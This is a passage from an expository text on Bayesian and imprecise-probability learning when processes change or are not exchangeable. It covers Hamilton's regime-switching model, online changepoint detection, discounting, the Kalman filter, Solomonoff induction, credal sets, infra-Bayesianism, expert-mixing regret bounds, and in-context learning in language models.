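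The other assumption is that the observer's actions don't affect the process. A trader who buys whenever she expects a price to rise may push the price up herself. As she learns, her forecasts and trading change, so the prices she is trying to predict may stop being stationary.

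## What happens to learning when the process changes?

A sequence can follow a simple rule and still have no long-run frequency for a learner to find. For example, a sequence could start with one 1, then two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s, with each block twice as long as the last. Every new block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the share of 1s swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

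| Observations so far | Share of 1s | Width of the IDM's interval (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.333 | 0.118 |
| 31 | 0.677 | 0.061 |
| 1,023 | 0.333 | 0.002 |
| 2,047 | 0.667 | 0.001 |
| 1,048,575 | 0.333 | 0.000002 |

The IDM's interval narrows anyway, because its width depends only on the number of observations. After 1,023 observations, the interval for the probability of a 1 is 0.333 to 0.335, but the next 1,024 observations are all 1s.

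A learner who counts transitions does much better. The first 1,048,575 observations contain only 19 changes of digit, so she gives a repeat of the latest digit a probability of about 0.99998. She is badly wrong at the start of each block, but new blocks start less and less often, so her forecasts merge weakly with those of someone who knows the rule.

Correct forecasts at every step do not guarantee that the average of the observations will settle down. In an example of Lu's, block k has length 2 to the power k², so the first four blocks have lengths 2, 16, 512 and 65,536, and a fair coin decides whether each block is all 0s or all 1s. A forecaster who knows this scheme assigns a probability of 0.5 to a 1 at the start of each block, and 0 or 1 for the rest of it. Her forecasts are correct, and her errors average out to zero. But by the end of the fifth block, 99.8% of the 33.6 million observations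 so far belong to that block, so the share of 1s is close to either 0 or 1. As more blocks follow, the share comes close to each of these values infinitely often.

Lu splits the average outcome into the average of the correct forecasts and the average of the surprises. The surprises cancel out in the long run for any process with bounded outcomes, so the average outcome settles only if the average forecast does. A learner's own choices can keep it from settling. Lu describes a program that chooses between two actions with different success rates and uses the average reward in each episode to make its next choice. It ends up alternating between the actions, and its overall success rate never settles. Lu does not suggest that this behaviour is typical.

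How well a learner can still do depends on what she knows about the changes. The process may return to old regimes under a fixed law, each change may bring new parameters, or the changes may follow no law that she can state.

### Regimes that recur

*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) treats an economy's moves in and out of recession as switches between two hidden regimes. It estimates that a typical US recession permanently lowers the level of output by 3%.

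Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains a simpler version of the model. Growth in quarter t is

yₜ = m(sₜ) + εₜ,

where sₜ is the regime, m(sₜ) is average growth in that regime, and εₜ is normally distributed noise. The regime follows a Markov chain, with probability pᵢⱼ of moving from regime i to regime j. When the model is fitted to US growth from 1947 to 2004, average annual growth is 4.62% in expansions and −0.48% in recessions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.34 percentage points. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.92 and a recession with probability 0.74.

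These estimates use only the growth figures. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research dates US recessions separately, and its dates imply similar values of 4.5%, −1.2%, 0.95 and 0.78.

Nobody observes the regime directly, so the learner has to infer it. Each quarter, she first uses the transition probabilities to predict the regime, then applies Bayes' rule to the new growth figure:

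P(sₜ = j | y₁, …, yₜ) ∝ f(yₜ | sₜ = j) × Σᵢ pᵢⱼ P(sₜ₋₁ = i | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here f is the probability density of the growth figure in regime j. This procedure is called a filter. Suppose the learner starts out 90% sure that the economy is expanding, and growth over the next three quarters is −2%, −2% and 5%.

| Growth this quarter | Probability of recession before seeing it | After seeing it | Forecast of next quarter's growth |
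|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 0.15 | 0.52 | 2.4% |
| −2% | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.4% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.30 | 3.2% |

After one bad quarter, she considers recession and expansion almost equally likely, because growth of −2% is unusual but not very rare in an expansion. Later figures also change her view of earlier quarters. The 5% growth in the third quarter lowers her probability that the second was part of a recession from 0.83 to 0.70.

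The regimes change according to a fixed law. If the chain starts in its long-run proportions, the whole process is stationary and ergodic, so an observer can learn its law from one long record. The economy with a hidden state in the previous section is a version of this model with two possible outcomes. Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that a learner who is unsure how persistent the economy's state is and how reliable the signals are will learn both, and that her forecasts will merge weakly with those of someone who knew both from the start.

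Even with an endless record, that person would still be uncertain about the current regime, because only the most recent quarters carry much information about it. With Hamilton's figures, her forecast for next quarter would be 4.2% if she were certain the economy was expanding now and 0.8% if she were certain it was in recession. In practice, errors in the estimated parameters make the regime probabilities even less reliable. Alvarez, Camacho and Ruiz show in *Inference on filtered and smoothed probabilities in Markov-switching autoregressive models* that this additional uncertainty is smaller when the regimes are far apart, the noise is low and the regimes last a long time.

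Learning the law can also take a long time. Hamilton (1989) used a model with extra terms for the influence of the previous four quarters, and estimated quarterly growth for 1952 to 1984 at 1.16% in expansions and −0.36% in recessions. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, refitted the model to revised data for the same years and found two other sets of estimates that fitted better. In both, the low-growth regime was a sharp fall in output that usually lasted one quarter. When Boldin extended the data by two years, to 1986, Hamilton's solution disappeared.

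The original sample had 131 quarters, but Hamilton's estimates imply that a full cycle of expansion and recession takes about 15 quarters, so the sample contained only about nine cycles. Boldin got more stable results from a model with three regimes (recession, normal expansion and rapid growth). The number of regimes is hard to test because, if there is only one, the switching probabilities have no true values to estimate and the usual statistical tests are not valid.

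### New parameters after each change

A change point may instead bring conditions that have never occurred before. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) assume that observations between two change points are i.i.d., and that each change brings new parameters drawn independently from a known prior. A learner then needs to know how many observations have been made since the last change. Adams and MacKay's method keeps a probability for every possible value of this number, called the run length r.

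Let H be the probability of a change after any given observation. For each run length, the learner multiplies three numbers: its current weight, the probability it gave to the new observation, and the probability that the run continues or ends. In symbols,

weight of r + 1 = (old weight of r) × P(xₜ | current run) × (1 − H),

weight of 0 = Σᵣ (old weight of r) × P(xₜ | current run) × H.

She then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Her forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts for the different run lengths.

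Suppose that after each toss, somebody swaps the coin with probability 0.02, and each new coin's bias is drawn from Ada's uniform prior. The learner knows that the last ten tosses all used the same coin and all came up heads. Before toss 11, she therefore gives a weight of 0.98 to that coin still being in use (a run of ten) and 0.02 to a new coin (a run of zero).

Toss 11 lands tails. By Laplace's rule, this had a probability of 1/12 if the coin was the old one and 1/2 if it was new. Multiplying by the prior probability of each coin gives 0.98 × 1/12 = 0.0817 and 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.0100, so the probability that toss 11 was of the old coin is 0.0817/0.0917, or 0.891. She then allows for another swap before toss 12. The probability is now 0.873 that the current coin has been tossed eleven times, 0.107 that it has been tossed once and 0.020 that it has not been tossed yet. The probabilities of heads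 in these three cases are 11/13, 1/3 and 1/2, and their weighted average gives a probability of 0.784 for heads on toss 12.

The table continues the example with more tails, and compares her with Ada, who does not allow for swaps.

| Tails after the ten heads | Probability that the latest toss was of the old coin | Her forecast of heads | Ada's forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.784 | 0.846 |
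| 2 | 0.623 | 0.586 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.378 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.249 | 0.688 |

Unlike Ada, who still gives the ten heads full weight, she has mostly stopped using them after four tails. But that leaves her with little evidence about the new coin. Adams and MacKay saw the same effect in measurements taken while drilling a well, where the forecasts became more uncertain immediately after each abrupt change in the readings.

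Within a run, the learner's beliefs become more precise again. *ARCADE* (2025) presents a method for controlling robots whose dynamics may change. When the method detects a change, it widens its uncertainty instead of discarding everything it has learned. The paper proves that, if the new data are informative enough, the posterior variance then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the change. In the coin example, runs last 50 tosses on average. After 50 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the learner's credences over its bias have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and she has to start again after the next swap.

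The exact method becomes slower as the record grows, because it tracks a hypothesis for every possible time of the last change. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (2024) gives a faster rule that compares only two hypotheses, "no change" and "a change just now". The rule mixes the old estimate with the default one in proportion to the probabilities of these hypotheses, and restarts if "no change" becomes too improbable.

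### What old regimes say about new ones

In Adams and MacKay's model, earlier runs give no information about the next one, because the learner already knows the distribution that new parameters are drawn from. If she does not know it, earlier runs are evidence about it. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, by Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (working paper 2004, journal version 2006), uses this idea to learn across breaks. They assume that the parameters of every regime are independent draws from one unknown "meta distribution", and update their beliefs about it as new regimes occur.

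This makes the regimes' parameters exchangeable, even though the observations are not. The learner can treat whole regimes much as Ada treats tosses. If earlier regimes were similar to one another, she can expect the next to be like them, but if they were very different, she remains unsure what the next will be like.

For example, suppose the biases of earlier coins averaged about 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the learner knew these two figures exactly, she could represent them by a beta prior worth 83 imaginary tosses. Her first forecast for a new coin would be 0.7, and one tail would lower it only to 0.69. If she returned to a uniform prior instead, her forecast would start at 0.5 and fall to 0.33 after the same tail.

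Hamilton's model is a special case in which the meta distribution has only a few possible values, so old regimes return exactly. Pesaran and colleagues note that this assumption, if true, makes the estimates more precise because there are fewer parameters to learn. If it is false, the estimates do not converge to the right values.

They applied their method to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. A model with six breaks, and so seven regimes, best fitted the monthly data from 1947 to 1997. For each future month, their forecast combines the current regime's parameters with new ones drawn from the meta distribution, weighted by the probability of a break before then. If breaks have a 1.5% chance of occurring each month, the current regime has an 83% chance of lasting a year but only a 40% chance of lasting five. Forecasts further ahead therefore depend more on what earlier regimes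 had in common.

| Method | Typical forecast error, 1998–2002 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Meta distribution, allowing for new breaks | 1.36 |
| Latest five years of data only | 2.00 |
| Older data discounted by a factor of 0.95 | 2.04 |
| All data, ignoring breaks | 2.06 |

This result is encouraging, but Pesaran and colleagues made their forecasts for all 60 months from a single date, December 1997. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, as they might after a break, so the comparison is little more than one trial.

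The number of regimes limits how much anyone can learn in this way, and six hundred months of data contained only seven. If a learner used an IDM with s = 2 to predict whether the next regime would have high volatility, her interval would be 2/9, or about 0.22, wide. More frequent observations within the same regimes would not narrow it. With so few regimes, the prior also matters. Pesaran and colleagues found that some prior settings forced the regimes' parameters too close together, though their results were stable across a range of other settings.

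Machine-learning researchers also use past changes to prepare for new ones. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) describes AURA, a system trained on records of changing environments to learn how a model's parameters tend to move. It then uses these patterns to adapt to new data, for example in a wireless receiver whose signal conditions keep changing.

### Changes without a known law

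*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) fits many methods for changing environments into one framework. The framework requires a model of the measurements, a variable that represents change (such as the time since the last change point) and a prior for the parameters given that variable. Some changes have no useful precedent, and a learner who knows no law for them has little basis for choosing the variable or the prior.

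She may still be able to put an upper bound on the chance of a change. Suppose she knows that a coin now lands heads 70% of the time, and that the chance of a swap before each toss is at most 2%, but a new coin could have any bias. Her probability of heads on the next toss then ranges from 0.686 to 0.706. For the toss 50 ahead, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.89. Past tosses cannot narrow these ranges, because she already knows the current coin's bias. Without an upper bound on the chance of a swap, both ranges run from 0 to 1.

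She may instead know only that the process changes slowly. A common method is to move the estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new observation. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) analyses a method of this kind for tracking the proportion of positive cases in a stream of data, when the proportion changes by at most δ per step. Apart from constant factors and a bias term, the long-run error is at most

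σ√α + δ/α,

where σ measures the noise in each observation. A large α makes the estimate noisy, and a small α makes it lag behind the changes. The best compromise makes α proportional to (δ/σ)^(2/3), and the error is then proportional to the cube root of δ. Change that is eight times slower only halves the error, and more data do not reduce it at all.

*Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) considers a forecaster who does not know how much the process changes. She aims to be calibrated, so that, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives rain a probability of 0.7. She repeatedly tests whether recent data look stationary, and each failed test shows that the process has changed. The more it changes, the fewer distinct probabilities she should use. Over T rounds with a level of change C, she should use on the order of √T or (T²/C)^(1/3) values, whichever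 is smaller. For 10,000 rounds, this is about 100 values if C is at most 100, but about 22 if C is 10,000.

### A floor on precision

Precision can have a limit even when the learner knows exactly how the process changes. Suppose she is estimating a mean that takes a random step with variance q before each observation, and the observations have a noise variance of 1. If the variance of her posterior is P, the next step raises it to P + q and the next observation lowers it to (P + q)/(P + q + 1). In the long run, these effects balance, so

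P = (P + q)/(P + q + 1), or P² + qP − q = 0.

With q = 0.01, P is about 0.095. Starting with no information, the learner reaches a variance of 0.099 after 20 observations, and another million observations lower it only to 0.095. If the mean were fixed, the learner's variance after n observations would be 1/n, so even an endless record of this drifting mean gives an estimate only about as precise as 10.5 observations of a fixed one.

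| Variance of each step, q | Lowest posterior variance | Equivalent observations of a fixed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.6 |

This learner uses the Kalman filter, the best possible method. Someone who did not know q could not do better on average, but she might do as well in the long run, because she can estimate q from how much the observations vary over time. *Bayesian Tracking of a Diffusing Target in Two and Three Dimensions* (2026) makes a similar argument about an observer tracking a randomly moving object. With enough data, she can try different values for the unknown parameters and succeed exactly when an observer who knew the true values would. In practice, there may be too many parameters to try, or too little data.

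### How fast to forget

With q = 0.01, the Kalman filter eventually moves its estimate 9.5% of the way towards each new observation, so the weight of an old observation falls by 9.5% at every step. A learner with imprecise beliefs can also discount old data. Suppose she uses an IDM with s = 2 but multiplies her past counts by 0.95 before adding each new observation. Her total count approaches 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, so her interval never becomes narrower than 2/22, or about 0.09.

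A discount factor closer to 1 gives a narrower interval but a slower response to change.

| Discount factor | Largest effective sample | Narrowest interval (s = 2) | Weight still on old data 20 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.167 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.091 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.020 | 82% |

Suppose the frequency of heads jumps from 0.3 to 0.7. Twenty tosses later, a learner with a factor of 0.99 has an interval of about 0.37 to 0.39, which is narrow but far from 0.7. With a factor of 0.90, her interval is about 0.54 to 0.71. This interval includes 0.7, but it would have been just as wide if the frequency had not changed.

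Responding quickly also makes a learner more vulnerable to outliers, because a single strange reading can look like the start of a new regime. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports simulations with both real changes and isolated outliers. One of two Bayesian agents followed the changes more closely at every frequency tested, while the other was less disturbed by the outliers. The next few observations usually show whether a strange reading was an outlier or the start of a change, as they did with the swapped coin, but a learner who must act at once cannot wait for them.

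She can choose the discount factor that would have given the best forecasts in the past. This works if the pace of change is stable. If the frequency has drifted slowly for a thousand observations, the best factor will be close to 1, so she will be slow to notice a sudden jump.

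## Can prediction converge without any symmetry assumption?

A Bayesian's forecasts can converge to the truth even if the process is neither exchangeable nor stationary, as long as she gave the true process some weight at the start. Take the sequence from the previous section that runs one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, whose frequency of 1s never settles. Suppose a learner gives this rule a probability of one in a million and otherwise agrees with Ada. After 15 observations, her credence in the rule is about 0.05. After 31 it is 0.999, because Ada gives those outcomes a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. From then on, the learner correctly expects every outcome, including the switch at the start of each block.

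### How much error a small weight allows

This learner's prior is a mixture of hypotheses. Let μ be the true process, w its weight and ξ the mixture. Like the earlier mixture of finite-memory models, ξ gives any record x at least w times the probability that μ gives it, because the other hypotheses can only add to the total:

ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x).

Mathematicians say that the mixture dominates μ. It follows that ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w), however long the record is.

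The probability of a record is the product of the forecasts for its successive outcomes, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per observation. At each step, let p be the true probability of a 1, given the record so far, and let q be the learner's. The expected value of that step's term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is never less than 2(p − q)². Adding up all the steps gives

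expected total of (p − q)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003) states the bound in this form. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ln(1/w) is 69.3 and the bound is 34.7. Each error of at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most 3,466, even in an endless record.

| Weight on the true process | Bound on the total squared error | Most errors of 0.1 or more to expect |
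|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 35 |
| One in a million | 6.9 | 691 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 34.7 | 3,466 |
| 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 2,773 | 277,259 |

If the true process is deterministic, the probabilities she gives to outcomes that do not occur add up to at most ln(1/w), according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). For the learner with the doubling rule, this bound is 13.8.

A finite total means that the errors shrink to zero with probability one, but rare large errors can still come very late. Solomonoff's inference that the squared errors must fall faster than 1/n is therefore true only in a loose sense. Suppose a process produces a billion 1s and then only 0s. A learner who gives this process a weight of one in a million, and the rest to "1s forever", will be almost certain of a 1 just before the first 0, so her only serious error comes after a billion correct forecasts.

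Ada gives no exact bias a positive weight, so the bound does not apply to her directly. However, her probability for any record of n tosses is at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that any coin gives it, so her total squared error is at most ½ ln(n + 1). That is 3.5 after 1,000 tosses and 6.9 after a million. *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* proves that the average error goes to zero if a weight like this declines more slowly than exponentially. But however slowly the weight falls to zero, there is some process and some forecaster for which the individual errors do not go to zero.

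### Forecasting the whole future

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if a learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process, her probabilities for the entire infinite future almost surely merge with the true ones. A learner who gives the truth positive weight meets this condition, as does any mixture that dominates the truth. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, notes that Kalai and Lehrer proved the converse in 1994, so a learner who does not meet the condition cannot merge in this strong sense.

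Therefore, no single learner can merge fully for every coin. She would need to give positive probability, for each bias θ, to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly θ. These events are mutually exclusive, so at most ten of them can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. This means only countably many can have positive probability, but there are uncountably many biases. A learner who gives positive probability to exactly 0.7 will merge fully if that is the bias, whereas Ada never will.

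### Which families of processes are predictable?

The snow forecaster example showed that no method succeeds on every sequence, so a learner needs to assume that the process belongs to some family. Ryabko asks which families allow success and finds that the learner needs to consider only mixtures. If any method predicts every process in a family, so does some mixture of countably many members of that family. This is true whether success means merging over the whole future or an average error that tends to zero.

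Ryabko also gives a test for the second kind of success. For each possible record of length n, take the highest probability that any process in the family gives it, then add up these probabilities. For a family with one member, the sum is 1. For the family of all coins, it is about 4.7 when n is 10, and never more than n + 1. For the family of all deterministic sequences, it is 2ⁿ, or 1,024 when n is 10. If the sum grows more slowly than exponentially, some forecaster's average error vanishes on every process in the family. This condition is not necessary, because the family of stationary processes fails it even though a forecaster's average error can vanish on them, as an earlier section explained.

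When the true process is not on the learner's list, her choice of weights can determine whether she succeeds. In one of Ryabko's examples, the sequence under hypothesis k is k 0s followed by 1s forever, but the true sequence is 0s forever. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², her probability of a 1 after n 0s is about 1/n, so she learns. If they are 2⁻ᵏ, the hypothesis that the 1s start now always has as much weight as all the hypotheses that they start later combined, so her probability of a 1 stays at 0.5 forever.

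Suppose the process might be anything, and the learner wants to forecast nearly as well as the best member of some large family of processes. Ryabko later showed that for some families, a method can do this, but every mixture of the family's members falls short of the best member by an amount that grows in proportion to time. Ryabko recommends choosing a family large enough to contain the true process, even if its members are too varied for any method's error to vanish.

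### A mixture of everything computable

In 1964, Solomonoff proposed including every process that a computer program can generate. There are infinitely many programs, but they form a countable list, so each process can have a positive weight. The usual weight is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. The bound on total squared error is then about 0.35K. In the table, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to a 100-bit program and 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ to a 1,000-byte program.

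This mixture predicts well even if the true process is not computable. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) compares it with any other mixture that a program can compute, such as Ada's. The universal mixture's expected total logarithmic score is worse by at most about K ln 2, where K is now the length of the rival's program. If Ada's rule takes 200 bits, the universal mixture's total score is at most about 139 points worse than hers, even on a coin whose bias no program can calculate.

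The guarantee of convergence still depends on realizability, meaning that the true process is among the hypotheses with positive weight. Here, this requires that the data come from a computable process. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, treats this as a genuine assumption about the world and quotes Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature does not share statisticians' computational limits.

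A second difficulty is that nobody can compute the forecasts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the reason in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any forecasting method that a program can carry out, a second program can run it at each step and choose a next outcome to which it gives a probability of at most 0.5. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method is wrong by at least 0.5 at every step. Against Ada's method, the second program can produce the alternating device's sequence again. She could add that sequence to her list of hypotheses, but she would then have a new method, and a program built the same way would produce another sequence on which it fails. No computable method therefore succeeds on every computable sequence.

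Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to get as close as possible. Their version also includes programs that may stop producing output, which makes it possible to list all the hypotheses and to approximate the probability of any record from below. Sterkenburg shows that forecasts, which are ratios of two such probabilities, cannot be approximated from below in the same way. A program can produce guesses that eventually approach the right forecast, but later guesses may be worse than earlier ones, and nobody can tell how close the latest one is.

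The weights also depend on the programming language, or "universal machine", in which we measure the length of programs. If simulating one machine on another takes 1,000 extra bits, changing machines can add 347 to the error bound. This constant makes no difference in the limit, but it can matter a great deal for any record we will actually see. A machine with "grue" as a built-in concept may give Gus's hypothesis more weight than Ada's. Solomonoff welcomed this freedom because it lets researchers build in concepts they expect to be useful, but choosing a machine then amounts to choosing a prior.

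*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the method's two problems, its dependence on the choice of machine and its incomputability, make each other worse. One defence is that the choice of machine does not matter because all the universal mixtures converge to the same forecasts when the process is computable. Another is that incomputability does not matter because we can use approximations. A defender cannot use both, because the approximations are not guaranteed to converge in this way. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for a suitably chosen machine, so the advice to approximate it rules out very little.

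### Credal sets of mixtures

A learner who cannot choose one set of weights can keep several, which together form her credal set. The error bound applies to each member separately. If the credal set is finite and every member gives the truth some positive weight, all the members' forecasts approach the true ones, and the credal set narrows. In an infinite credal set, the weights on the truth may have no positive lower bound, so the credal set may not narrow.

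Suppose every member splits its probability between "always heads" and a fair coin, and every toss lands heads. The table shows the learner's lower probability of heads on the next toss. Her upper probability is 1 throughout.

| Heads so far | "Always heads" has a weight of at least 2⁻²⁰ | Any positive weight allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5005 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.9999995 | 0.5 |

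With a minimum weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the set narrows abruptly after twenty heads. Without a minimum, belief inertia returns, because however long the record is, some member of the set starts with a weight so small that the record barely changes its predictions.

Even if every member of an infinite set gives the truth some minimum weight, the range of predictions may not narrow. Suppose the set has one member for each toss t, which gives a weight of 1/2 to "always heads" and 1/2 to "the first tail comes at toss t". After any number of heads, one member still gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of landing tails, so the range of probabilities for heads stays at 0.5 to 1. This happens even though each member makes only one serious error, because a different member makes it at each toss. The learner can avoid this by also limiting the weights on the alternatives. If no member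 gives more than 2⁻ᵗ to a first tail at toss t, the upper probability of tails after ten heads is about 0.001. This works for any countable list of hypotheses, as long as the limits on the alternatives have a finite sum.

Solomonoff's mixture can represent an imprecise belief. Because some of its programs stop producing output, its probabilities for the next outcome can add up to less than 1. Researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, or that an agent using the mixture dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) suggests treating it as total ignorance. The mixture then represents a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, whose members distribute the missing probability in every possible way.

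In Wyeth and Hutter's simplest example, half the probability is missing and the other half belongs to a fair coin. The first outcome is a 1 with probability between 0.25 and 0.75. If the learner updates every member of the set by Bayes' rule, then after ten 1s in a row the range for the next outcome widens to 0.0005 to 0.9995. The low end comes from a member that placed the missing half on ten 1s followed by a 0, and the high end from one that placed it on 1s forever. Every member initially gives the fair coin a weight of at least 1/2, but nothing limits the alternatives. They use the set to evaluate actions by their worst case, and acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

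### Hypotheses that leave something open

A learner might instead make each hypothesis imprecise. This is the idea of infra-Bayesianism, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes as Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory for learners whose hypotheses may not include the true process. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that an agent in the physical world cannot expect any of its hypotheses to describe that world exactly, because the world is far more complex than the agent. For example, a robot may have good probabilities for how a cup will move when pushed, but only a rough idea of what the people in the kitchen will do.

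In this framework, a hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions for the result of each action. The actual distribution can be a different member of the set each time, and can depend on what the agent has done. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

Suppose the coin with many tossers from an earlier section always has a chance of heads between 0.25 and 0.45, or always between 0.55 and 0.75, and the agent wins £1 for each correct guess. If the agent knew which interval was right, it could expect at least 55p per toss by always guessing the favoured side. Its regret is the difference between this guaranteed expected income and what it actually expects to earn. Appel and Kosoy prove, for two broad kinds of decision problem, that some algorithm's regret grows no faster than about √T over T rounds. Ignoring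 constants, that bound would be £100 over 10,000 tosses, or 1p per toss, and £1,000 over a million, or 0.1p per toss.

The agent learns enough to choose good actions, but it need not learn the chance of heads on the next toss more precisely than the given interval. A very wide hypothesis is almost certain to be true but guarantees little reward. The algorithms are also too slow for large problems. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate for the more complex of their two kinds of problem.

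*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds agents of this kind for small, finite problems. The agents' hypotheses combine probabilities with a fixed amount that the agent adds to the expected payoff. The comparison in the title is of worst-case performance, which these agents are designed to improve.

### Competing with experts

A learner can give up on true probabilities and try to forecast nearly as well as the best of several experts, who may be people, formulas or programs. Her loss on each forecast is its logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, and her regret is her total loss minus an expert's. If she mixes the experts and gives one expert weight w, her regret relative to that expert is at most ln(1/w) on every possible sequence. Sterkenburg's proof is the dominance inequality from the start of this section, with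 the expert in place of the true process. The proof assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from, so it involves no expected values.

With 1,000 equally weighted experts, the regret is at most 6.9, or 0.0007 per forecast over 10,000 forecasts. By comparison, always giving a probability of 0.5 leads to a loss of 0.693 per forecast.

The best single expert may be a poor standard if different experts do well at different times. The mixture also adjusts its weights slowly. Suppose one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.1. After 100 heads, the mixture needs 100 tails before it weights them equally again.

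Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, from the 1990s, prevents this. After each Bayesian update, it takes a fraction α of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts. With α = 0.01, the second expert's weight never falls below 0.01. After 100 heads, two tails make the two experts' weights about equal, and a third tail raises the second's to 0.89.

The method is equivalent to mixing all the possible schedules for switching between experts, so the same inequality gives its regret. With N experts and T forecasts, a schedule with k switches has a weight of

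(1/N) × (α/(N − 1))ᵏ × (1 − α)ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵏ,

and the regret relative to that schedule is at most the negative logarithm of this weight. The table uses 1,000 experts, 10,000 forecasts and the best α for each number of switches.

| Switches between experts | Most regret in total | Per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 84 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 667 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 5,445 | 0.54 |

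With five switches, the learner forecasts almost as well as someone who knew in advance which expert to follow and when. The guarantee is close to useless with 500 switches, because it allows regret nearly as large as the total loss from always forecasting 0.5. The learner does the same calculations as the filter for recurring regimes in the previous section, but this guarantee holds even if no law governs the changes.

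### Why low regret is not a converged belief

Regret measures a learner's performance relative to her experts, who may all predict badly. If each expert has a fixed probability of heads that it forecasts on every toss, a mixture of them will have low regret on the alternating device and still forecast about 0.5 each time.

The learner can have low regret without her forecasts approaching those of the best expert, because gains on some rounds can make up for losses on others. Suppose an expert always says 0.5, while the learner always gives one side 0.6. Relative to the expert, she gains 0.18 when that side comes up and loses 0.22 when it does not. If she favours the right side 55% of the time, her regret stays near zero, although her forecasts are always 0.1 away from the expert's. Sterkenburg reports a similar result for Solomonoff's mixtures: any two have bounded regret relative to each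 other, but there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Such sequences have probability zero under every computable process, but a guarantee for all sequences must still include them.

A Bayesian's regret bound also applies only to the experts in her own mixture. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies investors who compete by betting on uncertain outcomes. If a Bayesian investor's prior includes the true distribution, a condition called realizability, her regret stays bounded and she outlasts every competitor whose regret keeps growing. If her prior excludes it, her regret grows in proportion to time, and any competitor whose average regret tends to zero eventually drives her out of the market.

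### Do language models predict like Bayesian mixtures?

A language model is trained with the same logarithmic loss to predict each piece of a text from the pieces before it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) starts from an idea that Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues developed in 2024. If each training text comes from a process drawn at random from some list, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is exactly the Bayesian mixture over the list, weighted by how often each process occurs. A perfectly trained model would therefore update its predictions by Bayes' rule as a text unfolds, without further training.

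Real models are not perfectly trained. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes, 2024) tested several on exchangeable data, where a Bayesian's forecasts must form a martingale, as Ada's do. The forecasts of these models, which are now several generations old, violated this condition, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would.

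Li and Teng ask how much a small departure from the ideal mixture can matter. Suppose a model's total expected loss on its training distribution is 0.01 bits above the minimum, and a text's opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. After this opening, the model could give both possible outcomes a probability of 0.5 for the next 10,000 steps. Each step adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs only one time in a million, so this adds at most 0.01 bits to the total expected loss. But if the text follows a fixed rule, the model's total squared error is at least 2,500. The ideal mixture's is at most about 6.9 if the rule accounts for nearly all of that one-in-a-million probability.

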